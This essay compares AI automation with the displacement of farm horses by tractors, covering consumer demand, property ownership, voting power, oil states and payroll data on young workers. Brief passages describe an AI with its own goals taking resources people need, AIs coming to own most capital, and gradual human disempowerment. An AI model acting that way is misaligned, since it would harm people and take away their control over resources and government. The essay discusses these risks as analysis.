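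His most important argument is that companies keep inventing new products, whereas the formula assumes that machines make more and more of the same goods until nobody wants another. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Its share fell even though many people still prefer it and the company controls how much to make. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually spend all their money on songs, because they would have enough horses, cheese and yurts. Today people spend almost nothing on live singing and a great deal on cars and phones. He expects new products to keep drawing spending away from old ones when AI does the inventing.

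Finally, the rich may compete for status by owning things that make money. A billionaire could hire the largest household staff in the country, but might prefer to own the largest rocket company. Once machines can build machines, spending on such companies can grow without employing anybody.

Trammell concedes that some human work could hold its value. Audiences pay more to watch people play chess than to watch computers, even though computers play better.

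### Do the rich want the person or the service?

Albrecht's answer relies on research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri into why spending moved from farm goods to manufactured goods and then to services as countries became richer. Machines made some things cheaper than others, and rising incomes changed what people wanted. Both could have caused the shift, but Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than 75 per cent of it to rising incomes. Albrecht concludes that richer people have consistently wanted more services that involve people, and that AI will make everyone richer in the same way.

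Imas uses the same research and adds figures on American households in 2022. The richest fifth spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was higher for restaurants, entertainment and education.

This is good evidence that rich people buy more services, but weaker evidence that they want people to provide them. Throughout the period the research covers, a family that wanted a better education for its children had to hire teachers, and a patient who wanted better care had to pay nurses, whether or not they valued the human company. Spending on transport also rose with income in the nineteenth century, when much of it went on horses. An observer in 1890 could have concluded from household budgets that richer people wanted more horses, but that stopped being true once something else could pull the carriage.

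Trammell made a related objection in a comment on Imas's essay. At any given time, the rich spend more than the poor on human-made things, and this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. Yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost nothing on human performers, because so many new products have appeared since. So what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are that rich.

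Joachim Hubmer's research, which both sides cite, shows the same two forces in the United States. Richer households spend a larger fraction of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. But the labour share fell as the country got richer, because technology reduced the labour needed to make those goods faster than rising incomes increased demand for them. The recent record is therefore evidence for Trammell's view of the labour share. Imas accepts that the share may fall and claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, so they disagree about how far the share will fall.

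Better evidence would come from services where customers can choose between a person and an equally good machine. Taxis are the first large case. Trammell says that many passengers prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver. If that preference holds wherever both are available at the same price, passengers have been paying for the driving and place little or no value on the conversation. Similar tests with tutors, therapists and carers would be more revealing, because Imas's argument depends on jobs like these. The tests should continue as the machines get cheaper, because a parent who would pay 20 per cent extra for a human tutor may not pay ten times as much.

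Researchers could also repeat Hubmer's analysis as AI products spread. If rich households keep spending as large a share of their money on human labour, Albrecht and Imas are probably right. If the share falls first among the rich, who can afford the new products soonest, that would support Trammell. Surveys of how people spend their days could test his argument about time, by showing whether people with the best AI entertainment go to fewer concerts and restaurants even when they can easily afford to go.

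## Does owning property protect people whose work loses value?

Tractors made Americans richer while putting draft horses out of work. Steckel and White's *Engines of Growth* (2012) estimates how much poorer the country would have been in 1954 if its farmers had still relied on horses and mules. With the crop yields of 1954 but the methods of 1910, farming would have needed 14.4 million full-time workers instead of about 6 million. Steckel and White valued the labor of the other 8.4 million, who had left for jobs elsewhere, at the average factory wage of $1.65 an hour, or $27.8 billion a year. They then added the value of the exports, crop stocks and pasture that the horses would have eaten and subtracted the cost of the tractors' fuel, for a total of $29.2 billion, or 8.0 per cent of national output.

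Most of this gain went to people who bought food. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so bigger harvests mainly lowered prices, which left even poor families with more to spend on other things. But about 95 per cent of the estimated gain is the value of the work former farm workers did in their new jobs. If factories and offices had not hired them, the gain would have been far smaller.

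Horses owned nothing, so they had no claim on the land that had fed them, and farmers put it to other uses. Their owners did much better. Horses and mules on American farms were worth $2.6 billion in 1910 and about $230 million in 1954. But the combined value of animals and machinery, adjusted for inflation, hardly changed, going from $12.52 per acre of crops to $12.77. Farmers had exchanged one kind of property for another, sometimes by trading in horses for tractors. Horses and mules also made up only about 6 per cent of farm property in 1910, so a farm with the average mix would have lost 3 per cent of its property's value if their price had halved. Breeders lost more, because their whole business depended on the price of colts.

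Owning a farm was not always enough to live on, though. By 1954 almost half of American farm operators also had a paid job elsewhere, and more than a million worked at it for over 200 days a year. Tractors left them time for this work, and many presumably needed it because crop prices were low.

### An asset that nobody can sell

A worker whose skills lose value is in the position of both the horse and its owner. Skills are a kind of property, usually called human capital, because people spend years acquiring them and then earn a return in wages. A farmer who expected horse prices to fall in 1916 could sell his team to a more optimistic buyer. A bookkeeper who expects bookkeeping to lose its value can't sell her next twenty years of wages, because she can't transfer her skill to a buyer and courts won't enforce a contract to work for somebody for life. She also can't spread the risk across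 ten occupations, since few people have time to train for that many. If she borrowed to pay for her training, she still owes the money.

Suppose a worker has thirty years of work left and earns $50,000 a year. At 5 per cent interest, her future wages are worth about $769,000 today. The median family headed by somebody aged 35 to 44 has a net worth (what it owns minus what it owes) of $155,600, according to *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed* (Beren, 2026). If she is the only earner in such a family, her future wages make up 83 per cent of its combined net worth and future wages. If her pay halves for good, the family loses about $384,000, or 42 per cent of that total.

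She could protect herself by buying shares in companies that stand to gain from automation. But if those shares tripled in value while her pay halved, she would have needed $192,000 of them beforehand to make up the loss. That is more than the median family of her age owns, including its house.

### Who owns the machines

Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the ability to own capital a critical difference between people and horses. Individuals own every share in every company, directly or through retirement funds and the like, so the income from machines eventually goes to people. Tabarrok relies on the same point when he expects the owners of AI to spend their income on things that people can make.

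Owning property protects people as a group, but it protects a particular worker only if she is one of the owners. Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that ownership is very uneven, and cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the poorer half in the United States now owns 2.3 per cent, while the richest 1 per cent own 32.5 per cent, their largest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989.

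Shares are even more concentrated. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, shows how publicly traded shares were divided among American households in 2023. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) puts the value of American households' share portfolios at $67.77 trillion at the end of 2025. The last two columns below combine these figures, assuming about 130 million households and an income from shares of 4 per cent a year.

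| Households, by wealth | Portion of all shares | Average holding | Yearly income from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $28 million | $1.1 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $2.3 million | $90,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $78,000 | $3,100 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $10,000 | $400 |

Even if AI made shares pay ten times as much, the average household in the poorer half would receive about $4,000 a year, and many would receive nothing. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 56 per cent of families owned any shares in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, down from 58 per cent in 2022. The 19 per cent who held shares directly had a median of $30,000 and an average of $524,300, so most of the money was in a few very large portfolios.

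Share prices have risen strongly since 2022, but the gains have spread unevenly. The Federal Reserve interviews families every three years and published its latest results in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Median net worth rose by 2 per cent after inflation, to $215,900, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). *The Most Shocking Line in the Fed's New Wealth Report* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that it rose by 31 per cent among the tenth of families with the highest incomes and fell by 56 per cent among the quarter with the least wealth. The survey doesn't measure how much AI contributed to these changes.

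### Living on the median family's savings

Suppose pay disappeared and a family needed $40,000 a year. The next table uses the survey's median net worth for each age group, as Beren and EconoTimes report it. It shows the yearly income if all of that wealth earned 4 per cent, and then the return needed to produce the full $40,000.

| Age of head of family | Median net worth | Yearly income at 4% | Return needed for $40,000 |
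|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | $33,000 | $1,300 | 121% |
| 35–44 | $155,600 | $6,200 | 26% |
| 45–54 | $253,700 | $10,100 | 16% |
| 55–64 | $411,900 | $16,500 | 10% |
| 65–74 | $431,300 | $17,300 | 9% |
| 75 and over | $504,900 | $20,200 | 8% |
| All families | $215,900 | $8,600 | 19% |

If the median family sold everything it owned, it could live on the proceeds for a little over five years. The median family headed by someone under 35 could do so for only about ten months, so the people with the most future wages to lose own the least. Older families also have Social Security, which the survey leaves out of net worth, but taxes on current workers' wages fund most of it.

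The return in the 4 per cent column may be too low, since AI could raise the return on capital a great deal. Trammell and Patel think that interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5 per cent. At a 19 per cent return, the median family could live on the income from its wealth.

But those returns would go to assets that machines make more productive, which do not include ordinary houses. Trammell and Patel point out that real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and that a cheap house does not help produce computers, robots or energy. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people. A family with half of its $215,900 in a house would live there rent-free and, at 19 per cent, earn about $20,500 a year on the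 other half.

### Alaska's dividend

Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a "robot dividend" that would give everyone a share of the income from machines. Their model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests some of the state's oil revenue and pays a dividend to nearly every resident. Alaskans voted for the fund by two to one in 1976.

Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend was $1,884 per person in 2014. In 2025 it was $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The governor had proposed about $3,900. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the latest payment as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, so a family of four receives $4,800.

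The fund could pay more. It was worth $83 billion in 2025 and that year's dividend cost $685.3 million, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). That is about $121,000 in the fund for each recipient, which would earn about $4,800 a year at 4 per cent. Most of the money goes to public services instead, and the fund pays for 50 to 60 per cent of the state government's operations.

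Alaskans do benefit from those services, but they don't own their $121,000 as a shareholder would. They can't sell it or take it with them if they leave the state. The dividend is closer to a government benefit than to property. Since 2017 the legislature has set it in yearly budget negotiations, as Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains, and since 2020 it has approved larger dividends in election years.

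A national version that paid $1,200 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $408 billion a year. At a 4 per cent return, that would require a fund of about $10 trillion, equal to 15 per cent of the value of all the shares American households own. A dividend of $10,000 each, still far below a living wage, would require $85 trillion, more than all of those shares are worth. So a national dividend could replace wages only after AI had greatly increased what capital earns.

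### Would the gap keep growing?

In an essay published in December 2025, Trammell and Patel consider what would happen over generations. Piketty had argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated machines, each new machine earned less and the workers who used them earned more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

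If machines no longer need workers, children from poorer families can no longer narrow the wealth gap by earning good wages. Suppose one family has the median wealth of $215,900 and spends everything it earns, while another has $3.6 million, earns 7 per cent on it and saves half of that return. The richer family starts with 17 times as much, and has 33 times as much after twenty years and 66 times after forty. Without wages, Trammell and Patel argue, people's wealth would depend on what their parents had and how much of it they passed on. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to put their workers to better use.

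Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from property and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the American figure to exceed 0.75, because shares are more unevenly divided than other wealth. Ordinary savers also can't invest in many fast-growing companies because those companies are private. Private firms now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

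Their main remedy is a steep tax on large fortunes, coordinated across the world. Without coordination, investors would build elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and puts all new investment in the second after the first raises its tax. The second country would have twice as much of it as the first after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, but in less than a year at a 100 per cent return. They also favour taxing big inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps on top of a "baby bonus" for every child. In January 2026 Trammell added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving, but would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

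*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), one of several replies to Trammell and Patel, disputes their claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht estimates elsewhere that labour would keep at least 4.5 per cent of income, but this does little to rebut the second claim. Owners could still receive up to 95.5 per cent, so who they are would matter nearly as much as Trammell and Patel say.

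The essay is weaker as a prediction of poverty. Trammell and Patel themselves say that wages might be very high in absolute terms after full automation, and a family with a tiny fraction of a vast income could still live well. Small owners' prospects are harder to predict, because the essay also assumes that today's property rights survive. The technology writer Ben Thompson finds that assumption hard to reconcile with AI powerful enough to do everything, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. A reader who commented on the essay expects AI systems to end up owning nearly all capital, because new kinds of asset would appear quickly and the AIs would identify the valuable ones before people did.

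### Land, feed and legal title

The historian Lowenstein extends the argument about threats to property. People were fond of horses, but not fond enough to set aside huge areas of land for horse feed forever when the land was worth more in other uses. Lowenstein argues that an AI with its own goals would have the same strong incentive to use resources that people need, even if it bore them no ill will.

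Human owners face a milder version of this incentive. A landlord who likes the tenants may still sell the building to a company that wants the site for a data centre.

Legal title protects people whose work loses value if they already own something that the owners of AI systems want. A landowner can refuse to sell or can collect the price, whereas a horse could do neither when the farmer sold its pasture. Suppose demand from AI companies raises the value of a family's plot from $50,000 to $2 million. At a property tax of 1 per cent, the yearly bill for the land rises from $500 to $20,000. A family without wages would probably have to sell, but it would leave with $2 million. Tenants next door would get notice to move out and no money, which is closer to what happened to the horses.

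The protection that property offers also depends on somebody enforcing ownership. If people still control the courts and the police, it depends on whether voters would uphold property rights or redistribute property. Lowenstein considers the case where people have lost that control, and a deed then protects its owner only as long as the stronger side is willing to respect it.

A legal right to the Black Hills did not protect the Sioux from losing them. The Treaty of Fort Laramie reserved the land for the Sioux in 1868, but Congress took it in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation in 1980, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

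## Does having the vote protect them?

Most people whose work may lose value can vote, so unlike a horse whose pasture was sold, they have some influence over what the courts and the police enforce. Brynjolfsson and McAfee count this as a critical difference between people and horses. Voters could give themselves an income from the machines or restrict technologies that destroy jobs, and people who found their government indifferent could revolt. In 2015 they knew of few explicit limits on such technologies, but voters were already setting minimum wages and deciding whether Uber and Airbnb could operate.

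Many people who earned their living from horses could vote, and some tried to use the government against the tractor.

### The horse lobby

In 1890, tanning, harness-making, blacksmithing, butchering and other trades tied to animals employed one in eleven American factory workers and tradesmen, according to the Ellenberg chapter that Miller reprints. Grain farmers also had a stake in horses, since by one estimate draft animals ate 68 per cent of the country's oats, 45 per cent of its hay and 24 per cent of its corn. The Horse Association of America warned farmers that they were giving up a market for their own crops.

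The association mostly wanted the Department of Agriculture's endorsement. In November 1921 H. C. Taylor, a department economist, told the association's members about a study of 286 farms in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois. Tractors had been cheaper to run than horses in 1920, when feed was expensive, but horses had been cheaper in 1921. Wayne Dinsmore, the association's secretary, announced in a bulletin that the authorities had "unreservedly endorsed the horse". The tractor makers complained to the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry C. Wallace. After months of drafting, the department still declined to take sides.

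Dinsmore also tried to beat the tractor on speed. A farmer who drove eight or twelve horses at once could plough far more in a day than one with a small team. The association ran 380 demonstrations of these "big hitches" in Iowa alone in 1927 and 1928, and some South Dakota farmers who took up the idea did more work than two or three men had done before. But Ellenberg thinks the campaign was fatally flawed because it encouraged farmers to judge their power by the acres they covered in a day, and tractors were bound to win on that measure as they grew larger.

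During the Depression, according to Time, Dinsmore toured Illinois and Iowa and reported 18 horses at work in the fields for every tractor. That ratio overstated the horses' share of the work, because one tractor did the work of several horses. Farmers went back to buying tractors when times improved.

Other people wanted to stop the tractor. An Ohio farmer proposed a tax heavy enough to discourage sales, a Nebraska farmer wanted to end tractor manufacturing, and a Texas doctor wrote to President Roosevelt that all tractors and trucks must be destroyed. Even a president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farmers' organisation, had advised farmers to use more horses and fewer tractors, so that the horses would eat the surplus grain. A newspaper editorial, *Farmers Would Make a Mistake*, replied that nobody had ever suggested anything more harmful to American farming. The department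 refused to interfere, and its secretary wrote in 1941 that "farmers should be free to choose the type of power that they use".

The horse trade lost partly because it was asking farmers to give up tractors, which they had bought for themselves to save time and escape the daily care of horses. But when a company replaces its translators with AI, the company gains and the translators lose. Workers therefore have a clearer reason to vote for limits than farmers did, although they also benefit as customers when translation gets cheaper.

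### What farmers won instead

Farmers had more success getting help with their incomes. Crop prices collapsed after the First World War, and tractors helped keep them low. Olmstead and Rhode count this among the pressures for government farm programmes, though the Depression probably mattered more. Congress passed bills to raise farm prices in 1927 and 1928, but President Coolidge vetoed both. In 1933 Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which paid farmers to plant less. Getting this help took farmers twelve years, even though farm families were about a quarter of the population.

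The programme did not slow the spread of tractors, and in one way it encouraged it. A farmer with horses had to keep back part of the harvest as feed. Suppose the government allowed two farms to plant 100 acres of grain each. One farm keeps five horses, which eat the produce of 15 acres, so it sells the crop from 85. The other has a tractor and sells the crop from all 100, almost 18 per cent more, though it has to buy fuel.

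The programme did not keep people on the land either. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had reduced the labour farms needed by the equivalent of 1.72 million workers, more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. They calculate that the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms without the tractor.

In the South, federal money usually went to large landowners, while small farmers, tenants and sharecroppers got little. Many of those tenants and sharecroppers could not vote, because Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to exclude Black people and many poor whites. The people who gained most from the programmes owned land and could vote.

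Governments still support farmers, even though most farming jobs have gone. A group can therefore keep its political protection after losing most of its jobs, at least if its remaining members still grow the country's food and own much of its land.

### Does a vote need work behind it?

People who lose their jobs to AI may not have land or anything else the government needs. *The Intelligence Curse*, an online book from 2025, gives two reasons why governments look after ordinary people. People pay taxes and produce things, so spending on schools and roads brings a return. They can also threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears, because the state can live on taxes from AI companies and educating a child no longer brings a return.

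Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument in a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. As summarized in *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, they argue that governments respond to citizens because citizens drive economic progress, and will become far less responsive once machines drive it instead.

Everybody would still have a legal right to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on people keeping the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests that taxing AI might do less economic harm than taxing wages, because people may work less when they keep less of each extra dollar, while AI systems may have no clear sense of leisure.

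But a government that wants to ignore an election has to consider how its opponents could respond. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, traces citizens' influence to what they could refuse to do. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could strike. States came to depend on taxing millions of ordinary people, and mass armies needed them to fight.

Strikes could become much weaker if wages fall as a share of national income. As a rough calculation, if wages make up 60 per cent of national income, a strike by one worker in ten cuts output by about 6 per cent while it lasts. If wages made up only 4.5 per cent, the minimum Albrecht calculated, the same strike would cut output by less than half of 1 per cent.

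*The Intelligence Curse* also draws on research into ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots had good weapons, and that elite held the power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so massed infantry replaced chariots, and economic inequality fell. Armies of autonomous weapons could reverse that change, because a ruler would need far fewer people to obey orders.

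However, the historical link between work and votes is looser than this argument needs. The essay on democracy concedes that no single accepted theory explains which of these developments led to democracy. Pensioners are a counterexample, since they no longer work and armies don't recruit them, yet they vote and governments in rich democracies pay them. A summary published by The Political Quarterly calls the relative prosperity of today's pensioners a significant political achievement. But workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to draw one themselves, and governments still depend on those workers.

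### Countries that live on oil

Countries that live on oil or minerals are the best available test of how governments treat people whose work they don't need. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Many have neglected their citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse. *Position* puts Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman among them, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty.

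That is badly wrong about Oman. Political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length, compare it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, both then had autocrats who ruled for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

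Eibl and Hertog argue that the threat of revolt led Oman's rulers to buy people off with generous public services. This supports Brynjolfsson and McAfee's claim that people can protect themselves by rebelling, or just by seeming likely to. *The Intelligence Curse* objects that such rulers can return to repression at any time, and that AI will make rebels much easier to find and defeat. The objection is plausible, since at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance by 2019, according to the essay on democracy.

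Norway did better without any threat of revolt. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway was a stable democracy from 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press, long before it discovered oil.

Other democracies have also coped well with oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries where the rate of oil discoveries had peaked with weighted mixes of countries that had earlier looked similar but had no such peak. On a democracy score from 0 to 1, the oil countries ended up 8 per cent lower on average, so a country whose comparison mix scored 0.50 would have scored 0.46. India and Colombia, which were already very democratic, showed no significant change. Caselli and Tesei, in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, also found that sudden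 resource income had no effect on democracies but made some autocracies harsher.

Scholars still dispute whether there is a resource curse on democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used records going back to 1800, found no evidence for one, and argued that earlier studies had confused cause and effect. Andersen and Ross have defended the older view. If Haber and Menaldo are right, oil is less dangerous to democracy than earlier studies suggested, which would not undermine the finding that established democracies survive it.

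This is good news for countries that are already democratic, but weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Masi and Ricciuti suspect that rulers tighten their control because oil is starting to run out, whereas AI keeps improving. More importantly, every democracy in these studies still needed its people. Norway's government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and most of the rest comes from an economy in which Norwegians work. Nobody has seen a democracy whose government could do without nearly all its workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

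*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. If rich countries come to depend on company taxes the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil, their governments will have less reason to care whether people work.

### Is there time to respond?

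The online reply *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would lose power, because the people who own the companies and run the governments would stay in charge if AI systems do what their owners want. That may be right, but it does little to reassure everyone else, and the reply accepts that states could stop serving most of their citizens. Its more hopeful argument is that a gradual loss of influence gives people time to notice and respond, whereas a sudden seizure of power might not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence, though angry voters could interrupt it.

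*Position* takes the opposite view of timing and calls for taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before governments lose their reasons to help citizens. Farmers' experience supports acting early. They needed twelve years to win their programme, even though the country could not have managed without them at any point in that time.

### Votes and contracts on AI

American voters are worried about AI and jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 64 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years.

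Legislators have responded cautiously. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which left states free to act. The next month Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, though therapists may still use it for paperwork. The law is mainly meant to protect patients, but it also reserves the work for people. In October Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

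Some of the new measures collect information but pay nothing to people who lose their jobs. Since March 2025 New York has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. In November Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies to report job losses caused by AI to the federal government.

Some unions have won firmer limits than legislators have set. In 2025, video-game performers ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that requires their consent before a company digitally copies them. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that raises wages by 62 per cent and bars fully automated equipment. They had closed their ports for three days the previous October, and employers could not move the cargo without them.

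## Do today's hiring and pay look like the start of such a decline?

Voters and unions can respond to a loss of work only after someone notices it, and the number of working horses was one of the last figures to fall. The table compares the main figures for horses with the closest measures for people.

| Figure | What happened to it | Nearest measure for people |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a grown horse, after inflation | More than halved between 1915 and 1925 | Pay, especially starting pay |
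| Foals per thousand horses and mules | Down 28% from 1910 to 1920, and another 46% by 1926 | Hiring of newcomers |
| Working horses and mules on farms | Peaked in 1923 | Total employment |

Horse prices and births fell during overlapping periods, but Olmstead and Rhode estimate that births followed prices with a delay of up to three years. If people's work were losing value in the same way, starting pay and the hiring of young people should weaken while total employment still looked healthy.

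### Why pay may hide the signal

Wages are a weaker early warning than horse prices were. A farmer who bought a horse in 1916 was paying for ten years of work or more, so doubts about whether horses would still be needed in 1925 lowered the price at once. A wage pays only for the current month's work, so employers' doubts about later years do little to lower it.

Employers also seldom cut pay, even when the work is worth less to them. Suppose a firm pays junior analysts $60,000 and hires everyone whose work it values at that much or more. Ten people apply, and the firm values their work at $56,000, $58,000 and so on up to $74,000, so it hires eight. Then AI reduces the value of each applicant's work by 10 per cent. If the salary stays at $60,000, the firm hires only four, although it would have hired the same eight at $54,000. The whole loss appears in hiring, and pay records show no change.

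Average pay might even rise, because juniors earn less than their colleagues and there are now fewer of them. Inflation can lower real pay without salary cuts, but it takes time. A salary frozen for three years while prices rise by 3 per cent a year loses about 8 per cent of its buying power. Hiring is therefore the better place to look first.

### What American payrolls show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks, as rated using OpenAI's GPT-4.

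Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent in the whole sample.

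Young people's employment fell behind because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers have left or lost their jobs less often since 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in others. This resembles the 1920s, when farmers bred fewer foals but kept the horses they had.

Using Anthropic's figures on how people use its Claude models, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over to Claude, but not where they mostly used it for help. One standard deviation more handing over of tasks (a typical difference between occupations) went with about 10 percentage points less employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and the difference shrank steadily with age.

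Base pay hardly varied with AI exposure. Among young people starting new jobs, real pay had no obvious link to it. People who stayed with one employer got slightly smaller real rises in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to the young. The records leave out bonuses and share awards, which are largest in the most exposed jobs, so they could miss some pay cuts. An analysis on the website of EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce, likewise found that the risk of replacement by AI had made no significant difference to wage growth across American occupations since 2019. Because wages adjust slowly, neither result is strong evidence against a later decline.

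### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their study, that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. One difficulty is separating AI's effect from the end of a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, but the other 17 came after ChatGPT's release and took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

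Occupations more exposed to AI also employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is better if graduates' prospects worsened for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, but it understates AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

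The gap is also much smaller in national figures. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, small enough that it could be chance, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll records. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the AI explanation is wrong. Job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and they argue that rising interest rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Their estimate barely changed when they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but they measured that sensitivity with data from before 2020, which mostly reflects industries that make goods. Interest rates probably explain part of the early decline but not the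 widening in 2025 and 2026.

### France, Canada and the Nordic countries

Researchers from the French central bank and the business school HEC Paris studied permanent contracts in France among people aged 21 to 29. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, they combined official records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of how firms use AI. A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, allowing for the need to be physically present or to deal with people. The ratings covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed to AI.

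By March 2026, permanent hiring of young people had fallen by 28 per cent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The exposed occupations were hiring about 75,000 fewer young people a year. The American foaling rate also fell by 28 per cent between 1910 and 1920, a period three times as long.

But departures from these jobs also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, and 200 join and 200 leave every year. If hiring and departures fall as much as they did in the most exposed French jobs, 144 join and 154 leave, so the occupation shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The number of American horses was shrinking by about 3 per cent a year in the early 1930s, because births had halved while old horses kept dying. French school leavers still face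 56 fewer openings out of every 200 in the most exposed jobs, partly because fewer people are leaving them.

*Generative AI*, the Banque de France's account of the study, adds that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The study gives good evidence that young people find it harder to get into exposed occupations. It cannot show how much of this AI caused, because anything else that affected office work after 2022 would also affect the figures.

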